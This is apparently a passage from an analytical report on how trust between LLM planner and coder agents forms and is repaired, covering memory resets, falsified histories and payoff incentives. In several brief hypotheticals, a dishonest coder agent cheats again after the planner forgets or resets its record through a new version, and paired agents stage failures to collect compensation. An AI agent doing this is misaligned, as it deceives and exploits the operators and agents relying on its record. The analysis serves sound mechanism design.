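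The mixed-memory tests by Liu and colleagues give some idea of what one forgiving language model can achieve. An agent that sees only the last two rounds acts a little like a forgiving one because it can't respond to older defections. In a public goods game with two agents that saw 80 rounds, a GPT-OSS-20B agent with this short memory kept cooperating, at a rate 33 percentage points higher than its partners. But it didn't restore cooperation across the group. Groups earned less when they included long-memory agents, and in the trust game a mixed pair cooperated less than two short-memory agents. These agents forgot because the experimenters hid the record, so the results don't show how an agent instructed to forgive would behave.

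### Forgetting and resets

Forgetting can lead a planner to retry a coder it has dropped only if the forgetting continues while the planner works alone. The forgetting factor from the earlier section reduces the weight of old results each time a new one comes in, so a planner that has stopped delegating never forgets. If the weight of a failure instead shrinks by a tenth with every task, whoever does it, the planner that dropped a coder after one failure tries it again after nine tasks. The planner will also return to a bad coder, and a dishonest one can cheat, wait until the planner has forgotten, and cheat again.

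Shorter memory can also help when two agents are both adapting. Meylahn and colleagues suggest shortening memory in groups whose payoffs favour distrust, because a few lucky rounds of cooperation are then more likely to become a lasting habit. By the same logic, shorter memory can let a few unlucky rounds end trust in groups whose payoffs favour it.

An operator can also delete the record and let the planner start again. If the planner starts from the loosely held 0.6, one reset lowers its chance of permanently losing a 0.9 coder from 11% to 1.2%, the same protection as the firmer starting belief gives. With a 0.4 coder, the planner loses about 1.9 per reset. A reset makes most sense when the cause of the failures has gone, such as after developers withdraw a faulty update. But if any new version number triggers a reset, a dishonest coder can clear its record by releasing a new version.

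Replacing the record with a false one is riskier. When Liu and colleagues filled most of the visible history with invented cooperation, language models cooperated again, but less when more real rounds remained visible. Inventing cooperation may be harmless when two agents are stuck in needless distrust. But if an operator added 78 invented successes to the record of a coder that is right half the time, a planner that started from Beta(1.2, 0.8) would accept about 155 tasks before its estimate fell below 2/3, even if it saw every error. It would lose about 78 more than by working alone.

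Liu and colleagues also raised Mistral-7B's cooperation to 100% in the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma by retraining it, which changes the model instead of the record. They present this as a test of their explanation, not a practical remedy. A model that cooperates in every round would also be easy to exploit.

### Changing the payoffs

Meylahn and colleagues think changing the payoffs may be the most effective way to increase trust in a population. Weber cites experiments in which different incentives improved coordination in groups of seven or eight people, and he mentions that managers could change payoffs temporarily.

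In the stag hunt between two coding agents, it matters which payoff the operator changes. Cooperating together pays 4, defecting pays 3, and cooperating alone pays nothing. A bigger reward for joint success won't persuade an agent that is certain its partner will defect, since it never expects to receive the reward. Compensation for cooperating alone does work. If the operator promises 3 to any agent whose partner lets it down, an agent with a trust estimate of x expects

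4x + 3(1 − x) = 3 + x

from cooperating, which is never less than the 3 it gets from defecting. If both agents respond to the promise, both cooperate at once and the operator pays nothing. After 14 rounds their estimates have passed 0.75 and it can withdraw the promise. If only one responds, the operator pays 3 per round until the other comes round, which takes 14 rounds and 42 units if it learns from what it sees.

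The compensation must not exceed 5, or two agents with the same owner could profit by staging failures. One would defect and earn 3 while the other claimed the compensation, and together they would earn more than the 8 they get by cooperating.

### Correcting both agents at once

Better evidence can't repair distrust between two adapting agents, because each is right to expect the other to defect. If an operator raises only one agent's trust, that agent's estimate becomes wrong, and further experience lowers it again.

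Suppose both agents' estimates have fallen to 0 and the operator raises A's to 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, A cooperates for three rounds while B defects. A's estimate falls to 0.73, below the 0.75 it needs to cooperate, and B's rises only to 0.27. Both then defect again, and A has lost 9.

For the repair to last, both agents' estimates have to rise a lot. The smallest total increase that works raises each estimate from 0 to 0.75. Even if A starts at 1, B must start at 0.69 or higher. Each agent is estimating what its partner will do, so telling A that B means well isn't enough. A also has to believe that B has been told the same about A. Weber's growing groups met a similar condition, because everyone knew what the newcomers had seen.

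An operator that controls both agents can make them cooperate for 14 rounds and then release them. Each agent earns 4 instead of 3 per round during that time, so the pair gains 28. An agent committed to cooperating would also get its partner to cooperate in 14 rounds, but it would lose 42 itself, and a partner that never adapts could exploit it indefinitely.

After 14 rounds, both agents' estimates are 0.77, and one accidental defection would lower the partner's estimate to 0.69 and end the cooperation. After 18 rounds the pair can survive one such mistake, and after 25 it can survive two in a row by the same agent. The method also depends on the payoffs, because in a prisoner's dilemma either agent could gain by defecting as soon as the operator released them.

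The language-model tests fit this account, although Liu and colleagues did not design them to compare one-sided with joint repairs. Cooperation recovered when they rewrote the agents' shared history, which presumably changed what both agents saw. When they shortened only one agent's memory, the other agent continued to defect more. Testing whether a joint repair lasts would require showing both agents the cooperative record once and then letting their own moves replace it.
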